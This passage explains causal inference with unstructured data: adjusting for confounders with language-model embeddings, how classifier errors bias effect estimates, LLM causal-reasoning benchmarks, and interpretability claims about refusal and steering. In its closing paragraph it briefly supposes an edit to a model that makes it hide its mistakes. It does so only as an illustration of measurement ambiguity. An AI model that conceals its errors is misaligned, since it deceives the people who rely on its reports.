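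The method relies on the fact that a confounder must affect both the treatment and the outcome, so the analyst can ignore anything in the abstract that doesn't help predict both. The analyst starts with BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns each document into an embedding, a fairly short list of numbers. The analyst then trains BERT to predict the treatment, predict the outcome, and fill in hidden words, all at the same time. The last task favours features that matter for understanding language. This makes sense because reviewers decide after reading the paper, so a confounder is probably something a reader would notice.

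If adjusting for the full text would give the correct effect, adjusting for an embedding of the text provably does too, as long as the embedding keeps everything that predicts the outcome or everything that predicts the treatment. This result doesn't help if the text leaves out the confounder. For example, if doctors judge severity partly by a patient's appearance and don't write this down, no embedding of their notes can contain it.

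Estimating the effect also requires overlap, and training an embedding to predict the treatment can destroy it. If an abstract contains the words "we prove", the paper has a theorem, so training can preserve those words in the embedding. The problem is unavoidable for a feature such as politeness, because the treatment can always be determined from the text.

Gui and Veitch therefore reduce each email to just two numbers: the predicted chance of a reply if the email is rude, Q0, and if it is polite, Q1. Two emails with the same pair of numbers count as comparable, however different their wording. The procedure has three steps:

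1. Train a language model to predict Q0 and Q1 from the text, using separate outputs for the two so that the model can't ignore the treatment.
2. Estimate g, the probability that an email is polite given its pair of numbers. (This g is not the codebook function.)
3. Combine the predictions and probabilities in a formula that corrects some of the errors in the predictions.

The formula comes from double machine learning, a method that uses one model for the outcome and another for the treatment. With Y = 1 for an answered email and Y = 0 for an unanswered one, the effect of politeness among the polite emails is

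[Σ over polite emails of (Y − Q0) − Σ over rude emails of w(Y − Q0)] / (number of polite emails)

where w = g/(1 − g). The emails in the table show how the correction works. Suppose a poor outcome model ignores the topic and sets Q0 to 62% for every email, but the analyst knows how g depends on the topic. The 100 polite emails received 58 answers, so the first sum is 58 − 62 = −4. Among simple questions, g is 0.2 and w is 0.25, and the rude emails got 56 answers where the model predicted 49.6. Among legal disputes, g is 0.8 and w is 4, and they got 6 where it predicted 12.4. The second sum is 0.25 × 6.4 − 4 × 6.4 = −24. The estimate is (−4 + 24)/100, or 20 points, which is correct even though the outcome model was wrong. If the text fully determined the tone, g would be 1 for every polite email and w would involve dividing by zero.

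The correction is less powerful in the actual method because the program calculates g from Q0 and Q1, so if those predictions didn't account for the topic, g wouldn't either. Gui and Veitch prove that the method works in large samples if the prediction errors shrink faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows. Without the correction, the errors would have to shrink faster than the square root grows, which is much harder for a language model to achieve.

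A test of the method used 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products and an invented outcome, so the true effect of a positive review was known. The new method's average error was smaller than that of the outcome model alone in seven of the eight settings. In one noisy setting with strong confounding and a true effect of 1, it was 0.049 instead of 0.548. But the new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of the simulations, compared with 0% to 2% for the outcome model alone.

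They also studied real consumer complaints to a financial regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was an increase of 20 points (confidence interval 17 to 23). A positive effect is plausible, but the true effect is unknown, and the simulations suggest that the interval is too narrow.

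The word "apparent" in the title of their paper reflects their assumption that the parts of an email that matter for the adjustment occur in both polite and rude emails. If only rude emails threatened to sue, and the threat affected the reply, the lack of overlap would be real. Values of g close to 0 or 1 for some emails could reveal the problem, but the method would still have no polite emails with threats to compare with the rude ones.

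### Using the numbers inside a generative model

A generative model such as Llama 3, Meta's open language model, computes long lists of numbers to produce each word. With random word choice turned off, the same internal numbers always produce the same text. Imai and Nakamura have the model either write new biographies or repeat existing ones word for word, and they use these numbers, R, as their representation of the text. Because R determines the text, it contains every feature of the text.

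A neural network then reduces R to a short summary f(R), which they call a deconfounder. With T for the treatment, it must satisfy

E[Y | T, f(R)] = E[Y | T, R]

so that, once the treatment is known, the summary predicts the outcome as well as the full representation does. R itself satisfies this equation but has no overlap, because it reveals the treatment. The network therefore has to be flexible enough to keep what affects the outcome and small enough to drop the rest. The remaining steps use double machine learning.

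The main assumption, separability, is that a writer could change the treatment without changing the confounding features. Military service seems separable from education, since a biography can mention the army whatever degree the candidate has. It is less clearly separable from length, because a sentence about the army makes the biography longer unless the writer removes another one. Nakamura and Imai (2026) give a clearer violation in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, a later paper on sequences. Nobody can change a passage's ideology while keeping its rhetoric and framing exactly the same. They advise researchers to define such a treatment broadly enough to include whatever has to change with it.

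Data can reveal some violations of separability. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) studies a property called independent support, which means that the values one feature can take don't depend on the value of another. On a scatter plot, two such features fill a rectangle, even if they are correlated and some parts of the rectangle contain few points. Separability implies independent support for the treatment and the confounding features. If some values of the learned summary occur only in texts with the treatment, either separability has failed or the summary still contains the treatment.

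Even a separable feature can stand for several changes. In Wang and Jordan's example, an editor can remove a dog's face from a photograph by erasing the dog or by turning its head away. They define the intervention as a random mixture of such edits, much as Xia and Bareinboim did with the cheap insurance plans. Egami and colleagues describe a similar problem in which two candidates' biographies may both mention military service, but one may add that the candidate received a dishonourable discharge. An estimated effect of "military service" therefore applies only to the mixture of mentions in the study.

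In simulations based on the candidate experiment, Imai and Nakamura's method produced smaller errors than earlier methods, and its confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. In the real data, military experience had a statistically significant effect on voters' ratings.

### Censored posts and protest photographs

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2025) applies the same approach to a text that contains confounders. It reanalyzes 75,324 posts by 4,155 users of Weibo, a Chinese social media site, to estimate how censoring a post affects its author over the next four weeks. Censored posts differ in content from uncensored ones, and their authors' later posts may differ too. The original study matched censored posts with uncensored ones on similar topics, which left only 879 posts,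 and found no clear effect on how much people posted. The new analysis finds that censorship makes people post less and raises the rate at which censors remove their later posts by much more than the original study estimated.

To check the adjustment, Imai and Nakamura added one more control variable, the share of words in each post that came from a list of 60 keywords related to censorship. If a method has already accounted for the content, adding this variable should hardly change its estimate. The table gives the size of the change as a multiple of the original estimate.

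| Outcome | New method, all posts | New method, matched posts | Topic matching, matched posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of later posts | 0.084 | 0.242 | 5.350 |
| Share later censored | 0.007 | 0.196 | 0.202 |
| Share later missing | 0.040 | 0.279 | 0.627 |

The new method looks far better than topic matching, but much of the improvement seems to come from being able to use all the posts. When both methods use the same matched posts, they are almost equal for later censorship. For the other outcomes, the topic matching figures are too imprecise for a firm comparison.

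The results also depended heavily on the choice of representation. Embeddings from Qwen3, a recent language model, gave results similar to the internal numbers, but embeddings from Sentence-BERT, an older model, reversed one result. With Sentence-BERT, censoring a post appeared to make the author's later posts less likely to be censored. An analyst who used only the older model would have had no obvious reason to distrust it.

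Imai and Nakamura stress that the model's internal numbers are guaranteed to contain everything in the text. The text itself already contains the same information, so the practical advantage must come from how the model arranges it, which makes the relevant part easier for a network to find in limited data.

Their study of images supports this explanation. People who looked at over 9,000 photographs of protests rated the night-time ones as more violent, perhaps because those show more fire, smoke and police. The researchers had Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reproduce each photograph, and adjusted for the numbers the generator used internally to represent it. This cut the estimated effect of night-time by more than half. The same kind of network produced a much larger estimate when it worked directly with the pixels, although the pixels contain at least as much information. Each image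 had 786,432 pixel values but only 16,384 internal numbers.

Imai and Nakamura didn't measure the true effect, but they expected it to be small because an editor could turn night into day without changing what the protesters are doing. The remaining effect could be real, since darkness may make a scene look threatening, or it could come from confounders that the method missed. Showing people edited versions of the same photographs would help settle the question, provided the editing changed only the time of day.

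### Treatments that unfold over time

All these methods treat a text or image as a single object. In May 2026, Nakamura and Imai extended their approach to sequences, such as the sentences of a text. An argument near the beginning can affect how a reader interprets the rest, and may also influence what the writer says next. Their method learns a separate summary for each segment and adjusts for the earlier ones.

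Overlap becomes harder to achieve as the sequence gets longer. Ten sentences that each either do or don't contain an argument allow 1,024 patterns, and most may never occur in the data. Instead of prescribing a pattern, the researchers ask what would happen if the argument became somewhat more or less common at a given position. If it now appears there with probability p, the new probability is

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

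where δ multiplies the odds. With p = 0.5 and δ = 2, the probability rises to two thirds. An argument that never appears at some position continues not to appear there, so the analyst doesn't need to know what it would have done.

Nakamura and Imai tested the method on simulated lists of numbers, because nobody can generate real sentences with a fully known causal structure. The confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They then reanalyzed a survey experiment by Fong and Grimmer about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Respondents read a short text made of randomly chosen arguments and said how strongly they agreed that the United States should support the protesters. Nakamura and Imai studied the argument that the United States had committed itself to Hong Kong's autonomy. They excluded the three-sentence texts, which always contained this argument, and kept the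 2,085 respondents who had read two sentences. Making the argument more common in the first sentence clearly changed the average response, but making it more common in the second had a much weaker effect.

The same framework could apply to audio, with short stretches of sound in place of sentences, though Nakamura and Imai have demonstrated it only on text. Researchers can apply text methods to speech transcripts, but transcripts leave out tone of voice and pauses, which may be the treatment they want to study. For video, Nakamura and Imai note that the representation would have to capture both sound and pictures. They also suggest recording people's reactions continuously while they listen or watch, which would provide many more observations than a single answer at the end.

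### When a program reads the outcome

If the outcome is in a video, the analyst may train a classifier to sort each frame into a category such as "grooming" or "not grooming". Even when a classifier is right 90% of the time, its effect on the estimate depends on which mistakes it makes in each group. In these invented examples, it classifies 90% of the frames correctly in both groups.

| True share of grooming, unexposed and exposed ants | The classifier's errors | Reported shares | True effect | Reported effect |
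| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 30% | In both groups, wrong about 10% of grooming frames and 10% of other frames | 26% and 34% | +10 points | +8 points |
| 20% and 20% | Misses grooming in unexposed ants, reports false grooming in exposed ants | 10% and 30% | 0 | +20 points |
| 20% and 30% | Reports false grooming in unexposed ants, misses grooming in exposed ants | 30% and 20% | +10 points | −10 points |

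When the error rates are the same in both groups, the estimated effect shrinks by a fifth, and an analyst who knows the rates can correct it by dividing by 0.8. When the rates differ, the classifier's errors can create an apparent effect or reverse a real one. The rates could differ if the chemical made the ants move differently, or if most of the exposed ants were filmed in brighter light. More video would reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

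One remedy is to have people label a random sample of frames from each group, measure the average error in each group, and subtract the difference between these averages from the reported effect. With 500 independent frames per group, this correction would be accurate to within about 4 points 95% of the time. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the sample would have to come from many different moments and recordings.

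Errors in reading a confounder also cause bias, even when they are equally common in every group. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors give a useless drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others, and 30% of the severely ill recover, compared with 70% of the others. The drug then appears to reduce recovery by 24 points. Adjusting for true severity removes this false effect, but adjusting for severity as read from the notes by a program with 90% accuracy leaves 11 points of it.

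### The ant videos

Riccardo Cadei and colleagues created a test for this problem from a real experiment. Their dataset, ISTAnt, consists of videos of groups of three ants that occasionally groom each other. The biologists assigned exposure to a chemical at random, so confounding isn't a concern, but people have labelled the behaviour in only some frames. A program has to label the rest well enough to estimate the effect of exposure on grooming. According to Yao and colleagues, Cadei's team could film several views and perform some interventions, but found that existing methods for recovering causal variables from either did not fit the data.

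Cadei and colleagues calculate the true effect from human labels for the whole experiment, then measure the bias from a classifier as a share of that effect. In a test where most of the videos had no labels, Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training produced an average bias of 100%, which could make the estimated effect disappear or double it.

They reduced the average to 20% with a penalty based on the invariance principle, which discourages the program from being more accurate on some videos than on others. Strengthening the penalty also improved the classification up to a point, then made it worse. A rough estimate of the bias on a small labelled sample was a reasonable but imperfect guide to choosing the strength. The penalty can't rule out bias, because it compares only how large the errors are. In the last two rows of the table above, for example, the classifier is equally accurate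 in both groups but makes opposite kinds of mistake.

Yao, Huang and colleagues treat a learned representation as a measuring instrument and ask what it must measure well for a given purpose. The requirements differ for confounders and outcomes. If a program returns the cube of a confounder, an analyst can still compare cases with the same value, since equal cubes mean equal values. Several confounders can also remain mixed, as long as the mixture keeps all the information about them. Recovering confounders only as a block is therefore enough to adjust for them.

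A distorted treatment or outcome is more harmful. Suppose every treated case has an outcome of 2, while half the untreated cases have 0 and half have 3. The treatment raises the average from 1.5 to 2. If the program returns the cube of each outcome, the average is 13.5 without treatment and 8 with it, so the treatment seems to lower the outcome. A theorem that guarantees recovery of a variable only up to an unknown rescaling is therefore not enough to estimate an average effect on that variable.

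In the ant videos, the T-MEX score tests whether the classifier's output differs between exposed and unexposed ants in frames where the true behaviour is the same. If it does, the classifier makes different errors in the two groups.

Yao, Huang and colleagues trained 2,400 models on ISTAnt and examined those with more than 80% accuracy. Effect estimates from models with a T-MEX score of 0, the best possible, clustered around the true effect. Models with a score of 1 had a larger average bias, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0047). Higher scores also went with more bias in simulations where a representation stood in for a confounder.

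Calculating the score doesn't require the labelled frames to be a representative sample of the whole experiment, but estimating the bias directly does. But a perfect score doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate of the effect. The classifier in the first row of the table would pass the test, because its error rates are the same for exposed and unexposed ants, but would still give an effect of 8 points instead of 10.

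## Whether large pretrained models remove the need to name variables: evidence from 2023

A researcher who estimates the effect of politeness has to define politeness first. Large pretrained models seem to need no such definitions. Developers train language models to predict text and video models to predict frames, without giving them a list of causal variables. Yet a language model can generate an explanation of why leaving a fridge open raises the electricity bill, and a video model can generate a clip of a robot picking up a bottle and putting it in a drawer. Perhaps models can learn suitable variables from enough raw data, so that nobody has to name them.

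### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the best theoretical argument for this view. An agent here is any system that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, and its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. The paper proves that if an agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training.

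The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose that each of the two lamps is either bright or dim, and that A drives B. B is bright 90% of the time if A is bright and 10% of the time if A is dim. An agent bets on whether B is bright without seeing the room, but an observer always tells it how she is about to interfere with the lamps. She can work out the effect of A on B from the bets alone:

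1. She announces a lottery. With probability p she will force lamp A to be bright, and otherwise she will turn lamp B down to dim.
2. Under this lottery, B is bright with probability 0.9p. A good agent bets on "dim" while p is small and on "bright" once 0.9p exceeds one half.
3. She raises p until the agent changes its bet, which happens at p = 0.556. Dividing 0.5 by 0.556 gives 0.9, the chance that B is bright when someone forces A to be bright.
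4. She repeats this with a lottery between forcing A to be dim and turning B up to bright. The agent's change of bet now reveals a chance of 0.1. Since 0.9 and 0.1 differ, A affects B.

If an imperfect agent's bets are right at most 2 percentage points less often than the best possible bets, the observer's first estimate will lie between 0.88 and 0.92. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all such changes.

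The theorem holds for almost all environments, apart from finely balanced ones. It doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's actions affect its score by changing the environment, as a robot's usually do, though Richens and Everitt expect they can extend it to these tasks.

However, the theorem assumes that the variables have already been chosen. It describes the environment by a set of variables that includes every common cause. Such a set always exists, and the agent doesn't have to know it or observe all of it. But there may be several such sets, and the theorem defines the changes in terms of one of them, because each basic change alters a variable without regard to the others. The observer in the example had to be able to say "force lamp A to be bright". If an agent instead coped with every movement of the control panel's two sliders, the same procedure would yield a model of overall brightness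 and balance.

A robust agent's behaviour therefore contains a causal model of the variables that define the changes the agent can cope with. The theorem doesn't determine which variables those should be. It also doesn't show that the agent has a separate internal number for each one, since it concerns only the information in the agent's decisions.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Footage of the lamps drifting by themselves, for example, leaves the causal model undetermined.

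In one experiment, training seems to have produced suitable variables. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal numbers represented the state of the board. When they changed this representation, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the new position. But the experimenters knew the game, so they knew which variables to look for.

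### Causal reasoning in 2026

Language-model agents can now carry out causal analyses of data, and they are improving quickly. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in data-science agents. GPT-6 came first on one of its leaderboards and fourth on another, where GLM 5.3 came first. The older GPT-5.5 came eleventh on both.

Results on other tests are weaker. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable.

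In *CausalGame* (2026), which has language-model agents play games that require causal thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.4, hardly more than the much smaller GPT-5 mini. All three models scored far lower in two of the games, with about 32 in one where the environment changes and below 28 in one with added noise. The result for the changed environment is especially relevant to the theorem, which ties causal knowledge to coping with changed conditions.

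One very poor result is probably due more to the test than to the models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gave 1,200 two-choice questions from a computer-generated set, CounterBench Alpha, to seven of OpenAI's models, and tested two of them with and without extra reasoning. All scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about as well as guessing. The newest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than GPT-3.5. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no general ability to reason about causes, scored 79.1%, which suggests that the program left clues to the answers in the questions it generated. The prompt also called for one-word answers, so the models could not write out their reasoning in the reply.

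Neither this test nor *The Illusion of What If* included GPT-6, so their results may understate what the best models can do. But a question in words already names its variables, so even a good answer shows only that a model can reason with them, not that it could have found them in pixels.

### Answers that start from names

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues showed that language models could often identify which of two variables causes the other from the variables' names, without any measurements. According to the survey *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed the best existing methods on a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs and on a dataset about nerve pain.

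Those existing methods do the opposite, analyzing the numbers and ignoring the names, so the two approaches can complement each other. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, 2024) found that combining GPT-4's answers about variable labels with causal discovery algorithms produced graphs closer to those drawn by experts than the algorithms alone did. But if the variables are "pixel 4,071" and "pixel 4,072", a language model can't infer from the names which causes which.

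*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that the models succeed by repeating causal facts from their training text. For example, a scientist could discover that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and using a method that works under suitable assumptions. A language model can learn the same fact from an encyclopedia that already states it.

This would explain how a model can answer causal questions without having done experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem, a general version of the lamp problem, states that observations can't determine the effects of interventions without causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues point out that the observations can be texts that state causal facts, which they call a "loop hole". A model that learns which words go together in these texts also learns some correct answers about interventions. It learns false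 claims in the same way, so it will sometimes be wrong.

"Causal Parrots" concludes that language models "cannot be causal", which goes further than its argument requires. People also learn most causal facts from others, and an answer from an encyclopedia is just as useful to someone who needs a known fact. The argument matters most when the answer isn't known yet or the case differs from the usual one.

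Later tests examined a cruder form of repetition, in which the model has memorized the graph it is asked to produce. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found strong signs that models had memorized widely used test graphs, but the extent varies. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5 nano reproduced Asia, a small graph about lung disease, almost perfectly. It got only two of the 15 arrows right for another graph and none for a third.

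*Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced informative variable names with the names of random animals, colours or atoms. It scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missing and false arrows. One method's scores on three graphs fell from 0.86, 0.65 and 0.92 to 0.46, 0.22 and 0.25. The drop shows how much the method relies on names, but not why, because renaming smoking "zebra" stops the language model both from recalling a memorized graph and from using what it knows about smoking.

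Other evidence suggests that memorized graphs aren't the whole explanation:

- *IGDA* (2025) tested a method that uses Llama 3 on a graph published in July 2024, too late to be in the model's training data, and the method still did well.
- *DMCD* (2026), which has a language model draft a graph from descriptions of the variables, found no evidence that memorized graphs explained its results.
- *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found that a language model's advice helped no more on graphs that were easy to recognize. A language model also produced the recognition scores, so this check is not conclusive.

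Language models can therefore apply general knowledge to graphs they have not seen, but in all of these tests people supplied the variables.

Newer models that learn causal discovery from numerical data also start from a list of variables. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a network on a very large and varied collection of artificial causal systems. Given a new table with one row per observation and one column per variable, the trained network can return a causal graph without the analyst choosing an algorithm. If each row were a photograph of the lamps, the columns would be pixels, and the network's graph would have arrows between pixels.

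Qiao and colleagues write that the role of such a model is to learn a broad range of assumptions, "not to remove" them. Their guarantee that the network can find the right graph applies only to a range of causal systems in which no wrong graph can fit the data perfectly. Researchers thus choose artificial systems instead of an algorithm, which doesn't change how the data's columns were defined.

### Asking a language model to propose variables

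If language models know many useful variables but can't be trusted to know how they are related in a particular dataset, a researcher can have them suggest the variables and let data decide the rest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, developed this idea into a method called COAT. Their main example is a set of apple reviews, each with a rating:

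1. A language model reads a few reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes factors that might explain the differences. It writes a rule for each factor. Sweetness, for instance, is 1 if the reviewer likes how sweet the apple is, −1 if its sweetness disappoints them, and 0 if they don't mention it.
2. A second language model applies the rules to every review, which turns the texts into a table.
3. A causal discovery algorithm, usually FCI, finds the rating's Markov blanket, the smallest set of factors that makes the others redundant for predicting the rating.
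4. The program groups the reviews by the factors in the blanket, and picks the group whose ratings these factors explain least well.
5. The first language model reads reviews from that group and proposes more factors. The loop ends when the blanket stops changing or after a set number of rounds, and the algorithm then draws a causal graph.

To test this, Liu and colleagues made up values for six factors and had GPT-4 write 200 reviews to match. Size, smell, taste, nutrition and market potential belonged in the Markov blanket, while juiciness was a decoy. When GPT-4o was given only the topic, 37% of the factors it proposed were correct. When it was shown some reviews once, 83% were correct, but it found only three of the five. With the full loop, all the factors it proposed were correct. The resulting graph had one error on average, compared with more than five when the researchers simply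 asked GPT-4o about each pair of factors.

The data helped most when the facts differed from what a language model would expect. In one test, an apple's market potential affected its rating, while the models tended to assume the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified 10% of the marks at the two ends of the line between these variables by reasoning about sample reviews, and 90% with COAT. Across five such tests, its accuracy rose from 48% to 88%. This is some evidence that the method does more than repeat known facts. GLM-4-Plus improved less, from 60% to 68%, so the gain depends on the model.

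COAT can also look for confounders. In a real experiment, emailing customers raised the share who visited a website by 6.09 percentage points. Liu and colleagues used a version of the data in which new customers differed from others in how often they got the email and how often they visited. Only artificial social media posts contained clues to who was new. The estimated effect was 0.18 points when GLM-4-Plus chose what to adjust for by its own reasoning, and 5.92 points with COAT. COAT's variables never included "new customer", but they did include stand-ins such as shopping frequency and spending.

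In a second, harder marketing experiment, the true effect of a text message on purchases was 3.32 points. The same model estimated 2.39 points with COAT and 73 without it.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the loop eventually finds everything in the text that helps predict the rating, if the language model always has some chance of proposing a useful new factor. For example, if ten of twenty rounds produced a useful factor, and each captured 30% of the information about the rating that earlier factors had missed, less than 3% (0.7¹⁰) would be left. The assumption that the model always has some chance of proposing a useful factor is reasonable for apples, but it could fail for a disease whose cause nobody has described, where a new variable would be most valuable.

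The tests also favour the method. A language model wrote the texts from factors that people had already put into words, so another language model could be expected to recover those factors. Labelling errors could also be a bigger problem elsewhere. In the apple data, GPT-4's errors showed no relation to the factors, but GPT-3.5's did (p = 0.03).

A proposed factor also needs as much scrutiny as any other variable. COAT's "sweetness" records what a reviewer wrote, and a reviewer who doesn't care about sweetness gets a 0 however sweet the apple is. Growing sweeter apples and persuading reviewers to mention sweetness are different interventions on this variable and could affect the rating differently. The Markov blanket doesn't reveal this ambiguity, because it depends only on which factors predict the rating.

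### Concepts from inside a model

A second approach looks for variables in the numbers that a pretrained model computes internally. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the role of causality in explaining language models, describes one such method, the sparse shift autoencoder. It takes the model's internal numbers for pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, and is trained to represent each difference as a change in as few learned coordinates as possible. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale.

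The choice of pairs determines what counts as a concept, much as the choice between knobs and sliders did for the lamps. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can't separate the two.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of when data under different conditions determine the concepts behind them. In this theory, a recorded attribute, such as an intervention or an instruction, changes the probabilities of hidden concepts, which produce the data. The analysis is based on the log ratio of the concepts' probability density under one attribute to their density under a reference attribute. Buchholz and colleagues use the same kind of ratio to compare environments.

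The same ratios show when a model can predict conditions it has never seen. Suppose the analyst has images from a room in which someone changed lamp A's drift, and from another in which someone disconnected the sensor and varied lamp B at random. Each action alters one mechanism, so the log ratio for doing both is the sum of the two separate log ratios. If every model she considers must obey this rule, any two that match on each action alone also match on both together. But the theory needs the attributes, so it doesn't show how to extract concepts from a pretrained model when nobody has recorded what varied in the data.

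### A video model that predicts motion first

Video models can also produce intermediate quantities before the final images. In *CausalWM*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will change in response to an instruction or an action. The model has 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They collected about 31,000 hours of video of people and robots handling objects and kept about 20,000.

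Given an image and an instruction, the program first predicts optical flow, which records how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. It then predicts pointmaps, which give each point's position in three dimensions. Finally, it uses both to predict the video. Each stage can use the results of earlier stages but not later ones. Xu and colleagues call this "causal chain-of-thought reasoning", after the way language models write out steps before answering.

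On a test of robot videos from three cameras, the program scored 66.04, slightly ahead of the best competitor in the comparison, which scored 65.54. On a second test it scored 89.9, and the next best model scored 89.7. Using one refinement step per stage instead of twenty cut its running time from 76 seconds to 15 and raised its score by about two points. The comparisons with competitors can't show how much the intermediate stages contribute, because the systems also differ in their training data and design.

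The developers, not the program, chose the intermediate quantities, optical flow and pointmaps, and existing programs extracted them from the training videos. These quantities are more like pixels than like objects such as lamps, because they assign a value to every point in the picture. A person can set the optical flow of a real scene only by moving the objects or the camera. The program calculates the stages in order from simple to complex, but this is not a causal order, because motion in the picture doesn't cause the positions of objects in the room.

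In one experiment with the same program, Xu and colleagues did use quantities that people can set. They replaced an intermediate stage with a drawing of how the robot's arms would move, calculated from its joint and gripper positions. After further training, the predicted videos followed those movements. Joint positions are good causal variables for a robot, but the engineers who built it had already defined them.

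### What a claim about a model's insides means

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, also start without named variables. They want to say, for example, that some part of a language model makes it refuse dangerous requests. But their raw data are the model's internal numbers, which aren't labelled "refusal" or "honesty", just as pixels aren't labelled "lamp".

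Joshi and colleagues argue that such a claim should specify the exact quantity it is about, the interventions that define it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out. They use refusal to show how different kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program can predict refusals from certain internal numbers | The numbers contain information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
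| Replacing the numbers changes how often the model refuses | The numbers affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether other parts can do the same, and whether new prompts give the same result |
| For one prompt, a particular replacement would have led to a refusal | The replacement would have worked in that case | Whether it would work in others |

In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, researchers might write that part of a model "encodes" a concept after showing only that changing that part affects the output. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable results, and some researchers may have meant such words loosely.

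Variables found inside a pretrained model are ambiguous in the same ways as other variables. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal numbers as a list in which most entries are zero for any given input. Researchers often treat each entry as a concept. But different lists can be about equally sparse and rebuild the internal numbers about equally well, so doing well on both measures doesn't show that the entries are the right variables. Locatello and colleagues had found the same problem with disentanglement.

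Researchers can also change a model's behavior, such as making it more polite, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal numbers. This shows that the pattern can control politeness, but it might also change the model's honesty or the length of its answers. Like exercise as a treatment for obesity, the pattern may affect the outcome by several routes.

Some researchers think no method can define a variable such as "truthfulness" without human judgment. They argue that somebody has to decide what the word means, and which edits count as changing truthfulness, before anyone can draw a causal graph of a language model. A precise edit to a few numbers doesn't settle this, and neither does an algorithm that finds features without labels, because people choose its data and constraints and then judge whether its results make sense. They recommend defining each concept in plain language, having a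 language model apply the definition, checking many examples by hand, and publishing the labelling procedure with the code so that others can dispute the definition.

Several studies give this view some support. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to trace factual knowledge to particular layers of a language model. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that this tracing didn't predict which layers were best to edit. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complicated maps between the two. Jørgensen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about features computed from pixels.

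Joshi and colleagues accept that people's choices matter, but deny that this makes the variables arbitrary. They compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but that a magnet can tell apart because only one is magnetized. Similarly, what researchers can learn about a language model depends on what they do to it. Once they choose the data and the interventions, mathematics determines which variables they can identify and which remain mixed.

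Neel Nanda and colleagues offer a more practical reply. Joshi and colleagues describe them as arguing that researchers should choose test tasks that matter for some final goal and judge a method by whether it succeeds at them, without asking whether it has found the true variables. This is sensible when the method will be used in the conditions in which it was tested, but Joshi and colleagues object that many methods stop working when conditions change. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and programs that read concepts from a model's internal numbers can fail on new kinds of text. Researchers can't predict these failures from a success rate alone.

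The argument for subjectivity is right that people choose how to define variables, but a chosen definition can still fail a test. Suppose researchers define "honesty" in a language model and find two edits that raise it by the same amount. They can run the same prompts with each edit, whereas a doctor can't test two drugs separately on the same patient at the same moment. If one edit makes the model admit its mistakes and the other makes it hide them, the effect of raising "honesty" depends on how it is raised, as with total cholesterol, and the researchers need a better variable.
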